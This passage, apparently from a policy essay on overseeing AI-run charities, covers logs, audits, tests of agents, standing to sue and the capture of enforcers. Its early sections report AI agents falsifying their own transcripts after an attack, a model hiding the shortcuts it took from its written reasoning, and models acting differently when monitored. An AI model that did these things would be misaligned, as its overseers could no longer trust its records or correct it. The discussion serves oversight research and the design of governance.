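An agent may also be able to alter its own records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry 2026) recounts that they relied mainly on transcripts and the agents' written reasoning, and that the agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. The falsifications they found were small, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable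 even to its own researchers. A river archive's enforcer would have far less access than these investigators did.

### When the written reason is not the real one

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Several results from late 2026 suggest that an enforcer should be cautious about treating this text as a candid set of minutes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a model came to write much less about shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task properly, while signs that it was taking them became more common. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them more than tripled, to over a third (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Google did not use the run in any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example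 of why Google does not penalise models for what they write in their reasoning.

In December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported more broadly that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A Chinese news story on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that one recent model solved much harder problems than its predecessors without writing down any working, and that models sometimes behave differently when monitored. AISI still considers monitoring useful.

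If the written reasoning is incomplete, an enforcer could try to examine the model's internal activity instead. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the need for this has become more urgent as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this research, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the company that built the model cannot yet rely mainly on these monitors, a court should not treat their output as proof of why an agent acted.

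This is a smaller problem for enforcers than it first appears, because human trustees also give reasons that flatter them, and courts have long judged trustees by what they did. In case (a), the best evidence is that the computers were doing unrelated work, whatever explanation the agent wrote down. Its written reasoning can still help to prove a breach. If the agent wrote that the archive did not need the machines, the directors would have trouble explaining why they approved the purchase. A written claim that the machines were for scanning old records would prove very little.

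### Compulsory logs

A legal duty to keep logs would be most useful if the agent could not write or edit them. Delaware's draft has the AI manager make and sign the record, so the record depends on the party it is meant to check. A safer rule would require separate software to record the agent's actions and store a copy with someone the agent does not control, such as the archive's bank or a university library.

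The log should also include the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model, because a change in either can cause drift. It has to be kept long enough to prove a breach that takes five years to become clear. The European Union's AI Act will require users of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months in most cases, but six months would be too short, and a river archive is unlikely to count as high-risk anyway. Keeping the log for ten years would match the California attorney general's time limit for suing.

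In case (a), such a log would show the purchase and, if it covered the new machines as well as the agent, what those machines were doing. In case (b), it would show when each record went offline. It would not show whether the agent was saving for a good reason, since the word "preservation" would appear in the log whether or not preservation was the real motive. Honest directors in case (c) would benefit most from the log, because they could use it to prove they had checked the satellite data before switching.

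### Independent audits

An enforcer would learn little more from an ordinary financial audit. The auditor checks whether the accounts are accurate, and in all three cases they could be. The archive, for example, did buy $2 million of computers, and its endowment did grow.

In an audit of purpose, the auditor would instead try to open a sample of the records, compare the number online with the year before, and ask what each large purchase was for. This would catch case (b) in the first year, probably well before a court would find a breach. It would catch case (a) if the auditor inspected the computers' workload as well as the invoices. In case (c), the auditor would need a hydrologist's help to judge whether the new measurements were good enough.

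Such an audit should come without warning. ACFE associates surprise audits with lower losses and faster detection of fraud, and an agent may also behave differently under observation. The auditor's letter should not go to an inbox that the agent reads. If the agent makes the archive's decisions, the archive should not choose the auditor.

Auditors could also examine the vendor. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside an AI developer and test its claims, for instance that its monitors cover every place where it uses its own agents. A first pilot is under way with OpenAI. The proposal concerns agents that developers use internally, but a similar inspection could check whether a vendor's logs are complete and whether customers' agents can alter them. No small charity could pay for such an inspection, but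 a single one could serve thousands of charities that rent the same model, so attorneys general would do better to ask for it jointly.

### Testing the agent

An enforcer can come close to recreating the situation in which an AI agent made a decision by giving a copy of the agent the same instructions and files that the original had. The enforcer can then change one fact at a time to see whether the copy makes the same decision. An enforcer can't test a human trustee's decision this way, because there is no way to put the trustee back in the position they were in last year.

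In case (a), the tester could tell the copy that the new computers would be available only to the archive and could not run more copies of the agent. If the copy then no longer chose to buy them, the original purchase probably had little to do with river levels. In case (b), the tester could ask the copy to plan the next ten annual budgets. If it planned to keep the archive closed in all of them, the enforcer would learn in the first year what would otherwise take five years to become obvious. That forecast would justify asking the directors for a plan, though it would not prove a breach. In case (c), the test could show whether the agent would return to the gauges if the satellite data proved inaccurate.

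The test needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have retired, and everything the agent had read. The tester would have to repeat each run many times because the same model can give different answers to the same question. A copy that recognised the test might also behave better than the original had, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. The archive's contract could require the vendor to keep old versions available for testing, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get that term.

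### AI tools that read the records

Software can read a log that a person would need three years to read, and AI companies already use it to review conversations in bulk. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude assess the safety of each conversation just after responding. Claude flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger AI checker considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1 percent.

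Even a 1 percent error rate over 365,000 actions a year would produce about 3,650 false alarms, or ten a day, and the retired hydrologist who might serve as the archive's enforcer would soon stop reading them. The rate could be higher in practice. Zhang and colleagues were looking for harmful requests, which are easier to define than a departure from a charity's purpose, and they measured success against another AI system's judgment.

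The method also has the model assess its own conversations. That suits a company looking for customers who misuse its product, but not an enforcer who suspects the agent itself. The enforcer's tool should use a model from a different developer, which is less likely to share the agent's blind spots. It should also compare the log with outside evidence such as bank statements, in case the agent has written entries meant to mislead.

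A tool that judged one action at a time could catch case (a), because a $2 million order stands out. It would probably miss case (b), in which the agent makes a series of small cuts, such as cancelling a server or postponing some scanning, that each look like ordinary thrift. To catch those, the enforcer would have to use the tool to look at the whole year and compare how many records the public could open in January and in December. In case (c), the tool would probably flag a lawful change, and a person would have to decide that it didn't matter.

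A much simpler program would work better than any of these tools in case (b). Every week it would pick 100 records at random, try to open them on the archive's public website, and email the results to the donor, the attorney general and a few hydrologists. It would need no access to the agent, its vendor or its logs. It would detect the closure within weeks, but it would miss the computers in case (a) because the archive would still be open.

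## Why enforcers who can sue often do not

The weekly program would notify the donor, the attorney general and a few hydrologists that most of the river archive had gone offline. Some of them could sue and the others could ask for permission to, but none would have to act. A lawsuit takes money and time, and if it succeeds, the benefit goes to the archive rather than to whoever sued.

### What a lawsuit is worth to the person who brings it

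Suppose managers have diverted $10 million from a charity's purpose, and a lawsuit to recover it would cost $500,000 and have a 60 percent chance of success. On average, the suit would recover $6 million for that purpose, twelve times its cost. The plaintiff would receive none of the money and would lose $500,000 whether or not the suit succeeded. A beneficiary entitled to a tenth of an ordinary trust would receive $600,000 on average from the same suit, more than its cost, and so might well bring it.

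In *Rethinking Who Can Sue a Charity* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 1998), Henry Hansmann argued that few private citizens will pay to sue a charity unless courts award them legal fees, because any money they recover will probably go to a charity.

The table shows how different payment rules would change the result.

| Rule | Plaintiff's average result | Purpose's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No reimbursement | −$500,000 | $6.0 million |
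| Recovered money covers the legal fees if the plaintiff wins | −$200,000 | $5.7 million |
| Charity covers the legal fees, win or lose (an indemnity) | $0 | $5.5 million |
| Plaintiff keeps 10 percent of the recovery (a bounty) | +$100,000 | $5.4 million |
| Fee award and 10 percent bounty together | +$400,000 | $5.1 million |

The two columns always add up to $5.5 million, so the rules only decide who gets it. (The table leaves out the cost of the defence, which often comes from the charity's money too.)

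Even if a winning plaintiff recovers their fees, they still face a 40 percent chance of losing $500,000. To break even on average, they would need an award of about $833,000 when they win. California courts can increase an award to reflect the risk of losing, but federal courts generally cannot. In England, the loser usually pays the winner's costs as well as their own. If the defence also cost $500,000, an English plaintiff would lose $400,000 on average.

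An indemnity only removes the loss, so potential enforcers still have no reason to act. In this example, a bounty of anything above 8.3 percent would be enough to give them one. Private people who sue over fraud against the government under the federal False Claims Act usually receive 15 to 30 percent of the recovery.

Bounties work badly for smaller sums and for purposes that managers neglect. In case (a), where the archive's agent spends $2 million on computers, a plaintiff with the same costs and odds would need 42 percent of the recovery to break even. In case (b), where the agent closes most of the archive and saves the income, the money is still in the bank, so there is nothing to recover and a bounty would pay nothing. A fee award would help in both cases because it depends on winning, not on the amount recovered.

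Some people sue anyway because they care about the charity. In the 1990s, six residents of Gloucester, Massachusetts, sued over the merger of their local hospital, and their lawyer, who also lived there, did not charge them. The judge dismissed their claim for lack of standing.

### How few officials there are

When an attorney general sues, the lawyers working on the lawsuit are unavailable for other cases. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, the first systematic survey of America's state charity offices, Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016) used data from 2013 and 2014 to count about 355 staff, including accountants and support workers, for about a million charities. That is one for every 2,800 charities, and many of the staff had other duties. Of the jurisdictions that replied, 31 percent had less than one full-time post for charity oversight.

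Departures from purpose were not the main concern of attorneys general's offices. In interviews about their most common areas of enforcement, 62 percent of officials named fundraising abuses and 36 percent named the enforcement of trusts. Only 14 percent of the offices required charities to notify them of amendments to their articles, so in most states a nonprofit corporation could rewrite its purpose clause without telling the official who was supposed to enforce it.

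More recent evidence suggests that the shortage has worsened. Atkins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), who are state and federal charity officials, write in *Charitable Oversight* that state resources have stayed largely static while the number of charities has grown. The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, granted tax-exempt status to more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. Many small charities now apply on a short form, and a study of those approved between 2015 and 2019 found that 26 to 46 percent did not qualify. These figures support the officials' account, although officials have an interest in bigger budgets.

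The charity regulator for England and Wales has far more staff per charity. According to the Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), it had 435 staff, excluding board members, for 171,112 charities, or one for every 390. It spent about £33 million, roughly £194 per charity. It closed 87 cases about regulatory concerns per full-time post, up from 55 two years earlier. But it opened only 69 statutory inquiries, its most serious kind of investigation, down from 112 the year before, and its chief executive admitted that its response times were not good enough. The Commission used its inquiry powers almost twice as often, so the fall in new inquiries does not by itself mean that it had become more lenient. In January 2026 it was recruiting 80 more people, according to ICAEW's *Commission announces major recruitment drive and tech investment* (2026).

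### The Missouri farm trust

An attorney general who lacks the staff to bring a case could let somebody else bring it, but one in Missouri helped to stop a private suit. Mary Katherine Axtell, who died in 1960, left a farm in Ray County to a charitable trust. Under her will, the trustee was to run it as a stock ranch and later, if funds allowed, as a boarding ranch where children aged five to twelve could learn about farm life. Spare money was to help "capable children" from two counties pay for higher education.

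About four decades later, local parents and students were suing the trustee, the Carroll County Trust Company. They alleged that it had never run either kind of ranch and had never helped anyone pay for an education. The trial judge let them represent a class that they said included at least 6,000 people. The attorney general, Jay Nixon, then joined the trustee in asking the Missouri Supreme Court to end the class's claims.

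The court agreed unanimously in 2003. Its opinion, reproduced in Ott Law Firm's *State ex rel. Jeremiah W. (Jay) Nixon, Attorney General* (2003), holds that the plaintiffs had no special interest because none could show a definite claim to a benefit. It quotes a treatise on the risk of "unreasonable and vexatious litigation" against trustees if any member of a large and changing class could sue. The attorney general was responsible for enforcing the trust.

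The opinion does not mention any action by Nixon against the trustee. He may have thought the allegations were weak, or that a class action would use up the trust's money. Even so, the court ended the claims without testing them, and the only person it recognised as able to enforce the charitable purpose was an official who had just opposed a lawsuit to do so.

Objecting to someone's standing takes an attorney general much less work than investigating a trustee for forty years of neglect. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by requiring an attorney general who objects to a private suit to investigate the complaint and report the result to the court. If the Axtell plaintiffs were wrong, a short report on the farm and the trust's accounts would have shown it.

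### The Cup Trust

The Charity Commission spent two years investigating the Cup Trust and then stopped, so a shortage of staff cannot fully explain what happened. The National Audit Office's *The Cup Trust* (2013) uses a simplified example to explain the charity's tax scheme. The charity borrowed £100,000, bought government bonds and sold them for £10, on condition that it later received a payment for their full value. A taxpayer bought the bonds for £500, sold them for £100,000 and gave the charity £100,100. The charity repaid its loan and was £110 better off. It then claimed £28,028 in tax relief on the "gift", and the taxpayer claimed another £25,025.

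The Commission had registered the charity eight days after it applied, judging it low risk even though its only trustee was a company in a tax haven. In March 2010 the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), passed on its concerns, and the Commission began to investigate. By April 2011 it was deciding whether to remove the charity from the register or disengage and leave the tax claims to HMRC. It eventually disengaged, partly to save resources, and closed the case in March 2012 without arranging any formal monitoring. By then the charity had given away about £55,000. A year later the total was £152,292, still less than a thousandth of the £176 million that had passed through it.

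HMRC had already said publicly that it did not accept claims of this kind, and it never paid these, so the tax money was fairly safe. But it was not HMRC's job to ask whether the trustee was serving the charity's purpose. When the trustee challenged the Commission's later inquiry, the First-tier Tribunal (Charity) (2013) upheld the inquiry but criticised the Commission for not acting sooner. The Commission could leave the tax question to HMRC, but it had its own duty to find out whether the trustee had acted prudently in adopting the scheme. The National Audit Office called the Commission's approach "too passive".

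In *The Cup Trust inquiry results (formerly a registered charity)* (2019), the Charity Commission defended closing its first case as a way to avoid prejudicing HMRC's enquiries. This concern is reasonable when two agencies are questioning the same people. It could justify a pause, but not a decision to stop monitoring the charity. The second inquiry lasted more than five years. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the last £11,529.84 went to a children's hospice charity, and the Commission disqualified the trustee and its three directors from serving as charity trustees for 15 years.

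The case was part of a pattern. The National Audit Office's *The regulatory effectiveness of the Charity Commission* (2013) found that the Commission had removed no trustees in three years, while its budget had fallen by 40 percent in real terms since 2007–08. The Commission often accepted trustees' assurances that they had fixed a problem, without checking even a sample of those assurances. An AI-run charity would be well placed to exploit this habit, because its agent could answer every letter within minutes with a polite, detailed assurance.

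### The case for restraint

Officials can fairly object that lawsuits are a poor measure of their work. Atkins and colleagues describe "progressive enforcement", in which an office starts with a letter, moves on to a warning or a settlement, and sues only if these fail. For example, New York's charities bureau searched tax returns to find charities that had reported unlawful loans to their own officers or directors. It sent the charities violation notices and made them get the money back, without suing anyone.

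Sometimes an attorney general only has to state a position. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, creditors tried to reach the Detroit Institute of Arts' collection, worth about $4.6 billion. Michigan's attorney general issued an opinion that the art was subject to a charitable trust. The bankruptcy judge thought this view would almost certainly prevail in court and approved a plan that kept the collection intact.

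Publicity can also hurt the charity an enforcer is trying to protect. Brody notes that charities under investigation worry about losing donations, staff and volunteers, and usually prefer to settle quietly even when they could contest the case in court. Brody also thinks too much enforcement could make boards afraid to take risks. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, adds that an attorney general can help a charity adapt by not enforcing an outdated restriction and letting it lapse. But Goodwin also finds that attorneys general cannot realistically monitor restricted gifts, so most charities are trusted to comply on their own.

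Selective enforcement is sensible because not every late report warrants a lawsuit, but outsiders cannot distinguish a quiet settlement from neglect. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, 85 percent of offices said they used informal resolutions and 88 percent said they used settlements. These figures count offices, not cases, so they do not show how many complaints led to any change. Offices could publish yearly totals of complaints, letters and corrected breaches without naming the charities, which would make it much easier to believe that they resolve complaints quietly rather than neglect them.

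Letters also work best on people who fear for their reputations. The directors of an AI-run charity might respond to one, but a memberless LLC may have no such people. An enforcer dealing with that kind of LLC should set a deadline and check the result independently, for instance by trying to open the archive's records.

### What cheap AI-run entities would do to caseloads

AI has already made it easier to apply for charitable status. Civil Society's *Commission considers using AI as charity applications surge to 1,000 a month* (2025) reports that the Charity Commission received more than 1,000 applications in a single month for the first time in July 2025, and that its head of registration linked the surge to applicants' apparent use of AI. The Commission received 11,759 applications in the year to March 2026, about 20 percent more than the year before. Many of these applications were poor.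 Civil Society's *Charities face rise in attacks from bad actors, Charity Commission warns* reports that the approval rate was 45 percent, down from 72 percent in 2016–17. Officials still have to read the applications they reject. These applicants are people using AI to fill in forms, but an agent that could set up charities by itself would add to the same queue.

In 2025–26 the Commission concluded about 29 cases for every 1,000 charities on its register. If a million AI-run charities joined the register and generated cases at the same rate, the Commission would need about 336 more full-time posts just to close them, compared with its present staff of 435. AI-run charities would also have few employees to make complaints, so the caseload could look manageable while more charities drifted from their purposes unnoticed.

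Small entities would be especially hard to police. If 10,000 of them held $50,000 each, together they would control $500 million, but none would be worth a $500,000 lawsuit. Enforcers would have to deal with them in groups. If thousands used the same agent, one investigation of that agent could cover them all. New York provides a good model. It searched tax returns, found many charities with the same problem, and sent them all the same kind of notice.

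AI should make enforcement cheaper too. If it cut the cost of the lawsuit in the first example from $500,000 to $50,000, a bounty of less than 1 percent would cover the plaintiff's risk. But the defendant's legal work would also become cheaper, and courts would still have a limited number of judges to hear the extra cases.

### Paying for enforcement

A registration fee is the simplest way to make an enforcer's budget grow with its workload. A fee averaging $50 a year from a million American charities would raise $50 million. At $150,000 per post, that would pay for about 333 more people, nearly doubling the number in the 2016 survey. The fee should rise with a charity's assets, so that a village choir pays almost nothing. A founder who created thousands of AI-run charities should pay a minimum fee for each one. The law would also have to reserve the money for enforcement, or legislators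 could spend it on something else.

An enforcer can also charge an entity for a particular review, as California can under its OpenAI memorandum. OpenAI can afford this, but a $500,000 review would cost the river archive more than it spends in a year. The archive's donor could instead set aside 2 percent of the endowment, or $200,000, in an account that the agent does not control. With a court's permission, an enforcer could use it to pay for an audit and the first stage of a lawsuit. This would not be a radical change, since many states already require charities and professional fundraisers to post bonds.

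Wider private standing would probably achieve little by itself. New Jersey's courts relaxed their standing rules for some charity cases in the 1960s, and in 1998 a state official told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that no surge of frivolous suits had followed. This suggests that few people will pay to enforce a purpose even when they can. Relator suits were "very rare" in California, where a state lawyer said "if a case is worth bringing, it's worth bringing ourselves".

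Combining wider standing with fee awards would be more useful. A California statute already lets courts award attorney's fees to plaintiffs who win a significant benefit for the public. For AI-run entities, fee awards are better than a bounty because they reward a plaintiff who gets a closed archive reopened as well as one who recovers money. To discourage weak cases, a judge could screen each suit at the start and award no fees to plaintiffs who lose.

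### When each enforcer waits for another

Giving more people the right to sue can make each of them less likely to use it. Suppose a lawsuit over the archive costs $500,000, and a donor values it at $600,000 after allowing for the chance of losing. If nobody else can sue, the donor will. If a second donor can also sue and values the lawsuit equally, each would rather let the other pay. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In the standard model, where the donors cannot coordinate, each sues with a probability of one in six, and 69 percent of the time neither does. With five such donors, the chance that nobody sues rises to 80 percent.

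Real enforcers can talk to each other, and some do it well. In 2015 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), all 50 states and the District of Columbia jointly sued Cancer Fund of America and three related sham charities, which they accused of taking more than $187 million from donors. Atkins and colleagues say such joint actions let small offices take part in cases they could not afford alone. Adding a second office also does not always mean that each does less. The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* found that states dividing charity oversight between two offices had more staff per charity, on average, than states with one, though this does not show how much enforcement the staff carried out.

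In the Cup Trust case, the Charity Commission and HMRC did talk, but the Commission still waited for HMRC to decide a question that would not have settled the one before the Commission. The Commission should have set a date for reopening the case whether or not HMRC had finished.

A founder can put similar deadlines in the entity's documents. The river archive's donor could give an appointed enforcer 60 days to act on a written complaint or explain in writing why not. After that, the right to sue and access to the $200,000 reserve would pass to a university library for another 60 days. If the library did not act either, the complaint would go to the attorney general with both explanations attached.

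## How enforcers are captured

Enforcers are captured when they come to serve those they should be watching, or some other interest, instead of the entity's purpose. Deadlines can move a complaint past an enforcer who is waiting for someone else to act, but they don't help if the next enforcer sides with the trustee. Capture rarely requires a bribe. An enforcer who depends on one party for the job, the fee and most of the facts will tend to see things that party's way. A founder can judge the risk by asking who appoints, pays and informs the enforcer, and who can remove them.

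### A trustee that polices its own enforcer

Under the Guernsey draft that Heape examined, only the trustee had a duty to ask the court to replace a failing enforcer. An enforcer usually fails by being too easy on the trustee, so Heape compared the rule to expecting a company to dismiss a lenient auditor. The comparison is apt because a company's members, like the people who gain from a purpose trust, have little power to sue the managers or the auditor.

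The draft also let a trustee's associates serve as enforcer. Heape infers that the drafters thought the enforcer's fiduciary duty would control the conflict of interest. They also added a rule against unauthorised profit. Neither the duty nor the rule deals with ordinary fees. Suppose a professional enforcer serves 40 trusts for $5,000 a year each, and the same trust company recommended her for 30 of them. If she sues that company over one trust, she puts $150,000 a year at risk. Even if she is honest, she could persuade herself that a polite letter is enough.

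Unless the terms of the trust allow dismissal, a trustee in Jersey or Guernsey must persuade a court to remove a strict enforcer. The rule therefore does more to protect good enforcers than to remove bad ones.

### What rotation does for auditors

Heape's remedy, compulsory rotation, already applies to many company auditors. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down from that role after five years, though the firm can stay. The European Union generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

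The evidence on rotation is mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found that Chinese auditors demanded more corrections to the accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first (*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, 2014). People seem to check more carefully when a successor is about to see their work. But in Italy, which has long made listed companies change audit firms, Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues found that the quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change, while the new auditor was still learning the business, than it was later (*Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, 2015).

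Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which change mattered most.

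Rotation is worth having for enforcers too, but it would achieve little if the trustee chose each successor. In the river-archive example, the retired hydrologist who acts as enforcer could serve for five years, after which a university library would name the next one. The enforcer's fee should come from an account the AI agent does not control. The outgoing and incoming enforcers should overlap for a few months. Otherwise, in case (b), where the agent takes most of the records offline and saves the income, a newcomer might assume the archive had always been that small.

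### The Bishop Estate

It is hard to find an independent person to make appointments. Princess Bernice Pauahi Bishop, who died in 1884, left most of her land in trust for what became the Kamehameha Schools. Her will directed the justices of Hawaii's Supreme Court to fill vacancies among the five trustees. By the 1990s the trust, known as the Bishop Estate, owned close to a tenth of Hawaii's land and was worth billions of dollars, and in some years each trustee received nearly $1 million.

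With pay that high, a seat on the board became a political prize. The trustees in 1997 included a former speaker of the state's House of Representatives, a former president of its Senate, and a former member of the commission that draws up the shortlists from which governors pick justices. Samuel King, a federal judge, and Randall Roth, a law professor, helped to expose the scandal and later described it in *Broken Trust* (2006).

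Some trustees had invested their own money in the same ventures as the estate, which gave them a personal interest in decisions about its funds. In 1995 the board cut the schools' outreach programs while leaving large amounts of income unspent. This was much like case (b), but with human trustees instead of the agent.

The abuse lasted because almost everyone who could have stopped it had some tie to the estate. A lawsuit against the trustees could end up before the justices who had appointed them. The estate employed one state senator and paid a monthly retainer to the chairman of the House judiciary committee. Hawaii's governor chooses the attorney general, and some trustees had been governors' political allies. A court-appointed reviewer, called a master, examined the accounts, but for years this changed very little.

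People outside that circle ended it. In 1997 students, parents, teachers and alumni organised in response to a trustee's heavy-handed interference in the school and marched on the estate's headquarters. That August, King, Roth and three other prominent figures published an essay about the trustees in the *Honolulu Star-Bulletin*. Within days Governor Ben Cayetano told the attorney general, Margery Bronster, to investigate. In December four of the five justices announced that they would stop appointing trustees.

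The Internal Revenue Service, which did not depend on Hawaii's politicians, then threatened to end the estate's tax exemption unless the trustees left. In May 1999 a state judge removed four of them, and the fifth resigned.

Bronster had lost her own job about a week earlier. Cayetano had nominated her for a second term, but the state Senate rejected her by 14 votes to 11. Many people in Hawaii saw the vote as punishment for the investigation, a risk she could have avoided by leaving the estate alone.

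According to court papers that Brody cites, the trustees also considered escaping supervision by moving the estate out of Hawaii, and even to a Sioux reservation in South Dakota to get away from the federal tax agency. They hesitated because a trust needed a court's approval to move. An AI-run company could often move its registration to another state without asking a court. OpenAI's promise to notify California before it moves its headquarters therefore helps protect the attorney general's supervision as well as the state's economy.

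The estate now pays its trustees much less, and a court chooses them from a screening committee's list. An appointed enforcer's fee should be set with the same caution. If there is no fee, the enforcer has no reason to do the work, but if the fee is far more than the work is worth, people will want the office as a reward and will avoid offending whoever grants it.

### The Hershey sale

An attorney general who is independent of the trustees may still depend on voters. Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created a trust in 1909 for a school for orphan boys, and he later gave the trust his shares in the chocolate company. By 2002 the school spent $93,000 a year on each of the 1,200 poor children it housed and taught, and still had more than $850 million it had been unable to spend. Shares in Hershey Foods made up 52 percent of the trust's assets and carried 77 percent of the company's votes.

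Brody traces the dispute to a meeting in December 2001, when an official from the office of Mike Fisher, Pennsylvania's attorney general, suggested that the trust diversify. The trustees took this as a warning that they could be liable if they did not consider selling the company. The following July they announced that they would explore a sale. Hershey residents feared for their jobs and put up signs reading "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was by then the Republican candidate for governor, asked a court to stop any sale made without the court's approval.

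Judge Warren Morgan granted a temporary order on September 4. On September 17 the board considered two offers, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, which promised to keep jobs in the town. The board voted 10–7 to abandon the sale. The next day an appeal court upheld Morgan's order.

Fisher lost the election in November, but his side won the dispute. The legislature passed a law making it harder for the trust to sell, and ten trustees resigned, including all seven who had supported the Wrigley offer. Local people formed a majority of the new board.

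Brody thinks the intervention was political, and writes that Fisher "practically treated the Hershey assets as his election campaign funds". One of Fisher's campaign advertisements credited him with saving 6,000 jobs, although he said that his candidacy had played no part in the case. In his petition, Fisher accepted that a sale would probably make the trust richer, but objected that the region could lose jobs, businesses and tax revenue. Protecting these was not the trust's purpose, which was to care for poor children.

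In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimate that the Pennsylvania attorney general's intervention cost the Hershey trust about $850 million. Hershey's share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news that the trust might sell the company, then fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned the plan.

The case for Fisher is that he protected what Milton Hershey had built. Judge Morgan emphasised that the company was healthy and the school had ample money. He saw no explanation of why the trust could not keep control and still raise more if the school ever needed it. He also held that a charitable trust benefits the public as well as its named beneficiaries, and that the attorney general must make sure the two sets of interests are compatible.

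Morgan's question about control was fair, and the trustees should have had to answer it. But the evidence that the founder wanted the trust to keep control is weaker than the town's affection for him suggests. The trust document let the trustees choose their investments. According to the trustees' court filing, Hershey himself planned a merger in 1929 that would have ended the trust's control, and only the stock market crash prevented it.

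The dissenting appeal judge, Dante Pellegrini, proposed a better rule: an attorney general who invokes the public's interest must tie it to the settlor's express wishes. Under that rule, Fisher could have argued that the school would be worse off, but not that the town would be. At the hearing, the court's president had worried that an attorney general might become "sort of a super trustee" under the approach the majority took.

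Brody suggests that a wealthy charity with few political allies may tempt a state. An AI-run charity could fit this description better than the Hershey trust did, because it might have a large endowment but no employees, students or alumni to defend it. If the river archive had $1 billion instead of $10 million, an ambitious attorney general could demand that it build a data centre in a town that needed jobs, and the directors, who approve everything their agent proposes, might not resist. Brody adds that private parties rarely have standing to complain when an attorney general goes too far.

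### Delaware's partnership with Norm Ai

Concerns about capture have arisen in Delaware before the state has any AI companies (AICs) to supervise. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, who would run the test of AICs, promotes the test jointly with John Nay, the founder of the compliance-software firm Norm Ai. Norm Ai's website reprints the article by Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) and introduces it as an announcement of the company's partnership with the state.

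Their article says Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership to develop the "framework for industry engagement". They argue that a ban would fail and that a supervised test would give legislators a record to learn from. They also invite companies that build agents to help develop the framework. The article does not explain why the state chose Norm Ai.

There is a reasonable case for working with such a firm. Patibanda-Sanchez told Delaware's AI Commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", Government Technology reported, and people who build compliance software can answer some of those questions. The bill's principal drafter, according to Spotlight Delaware, was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger; Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez did not write it together. Private lawyers have long drafted much of Delaware's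 company law.

Norm Ai would have a conflict of interest if it sold compliance software to AICs. Such software could help AICs keep the records that the draft requires and stay within their stated purposes. But Norm Ai would gain from each company the state admitted, and the state might rely on its products to find out whether those companies were complying. Officials could avoid this by barring Norm Ai from selling to AICs during the test, or at least by publishing the terms of the partnership.

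The Delaware General Assembly's draft would also concentrate appointments. The supervising committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, whom the governor appoints under the state's constitution. The governor would choose four more members and the Secretary would choose two, so the governor would directly or indirectly select at least seven. Whoever appointed these seven could remove them at will, and six votes would be enough to act. Two of the governor's choices must have experience developing or implementing AI, which probably means people from the industry. The draft's rules for the committee do not require members to step aside from decisions about their clients or investments, although Delaware's general ethics law for public officials would probably apply.

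Revenue also gives the state a reason to be lenient. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. If 100,000 AICs each paid the proposed annual tax of $1,000, the state would receive $100 million a year. A small test would bring in very little, and the draft limits the application fee to roughly what supervision costs. The larger revenue would come if legislators made AICs permanent, and the committee that ran the test would write the final report on it. The draft lets the committee share records with the state auditor, who would be a better author for that report.

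Delaware also wants to keep the companies it has. When its attorney general settled with OpenAI, the governor stressed that the company had always called the state its corporate home (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025). The attorney general is elected separately and need not share the governor's priorities, but any official who treats a company harshly knows that it can register elsewhere.

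Scholars have argued about this incentive for decades. William Cary claimed in 1974 that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, so managers who wanted to raise money had reason to choose good ones. Winter's reply has force for ordinary companies, but it does not apply to an ownerless entity, which has no investors to notice that its purpose is poorly protected. Its founder may care, but after the founder dies nobody has a financial reason to move it to a stricter state.

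### Developers that supply the monitor

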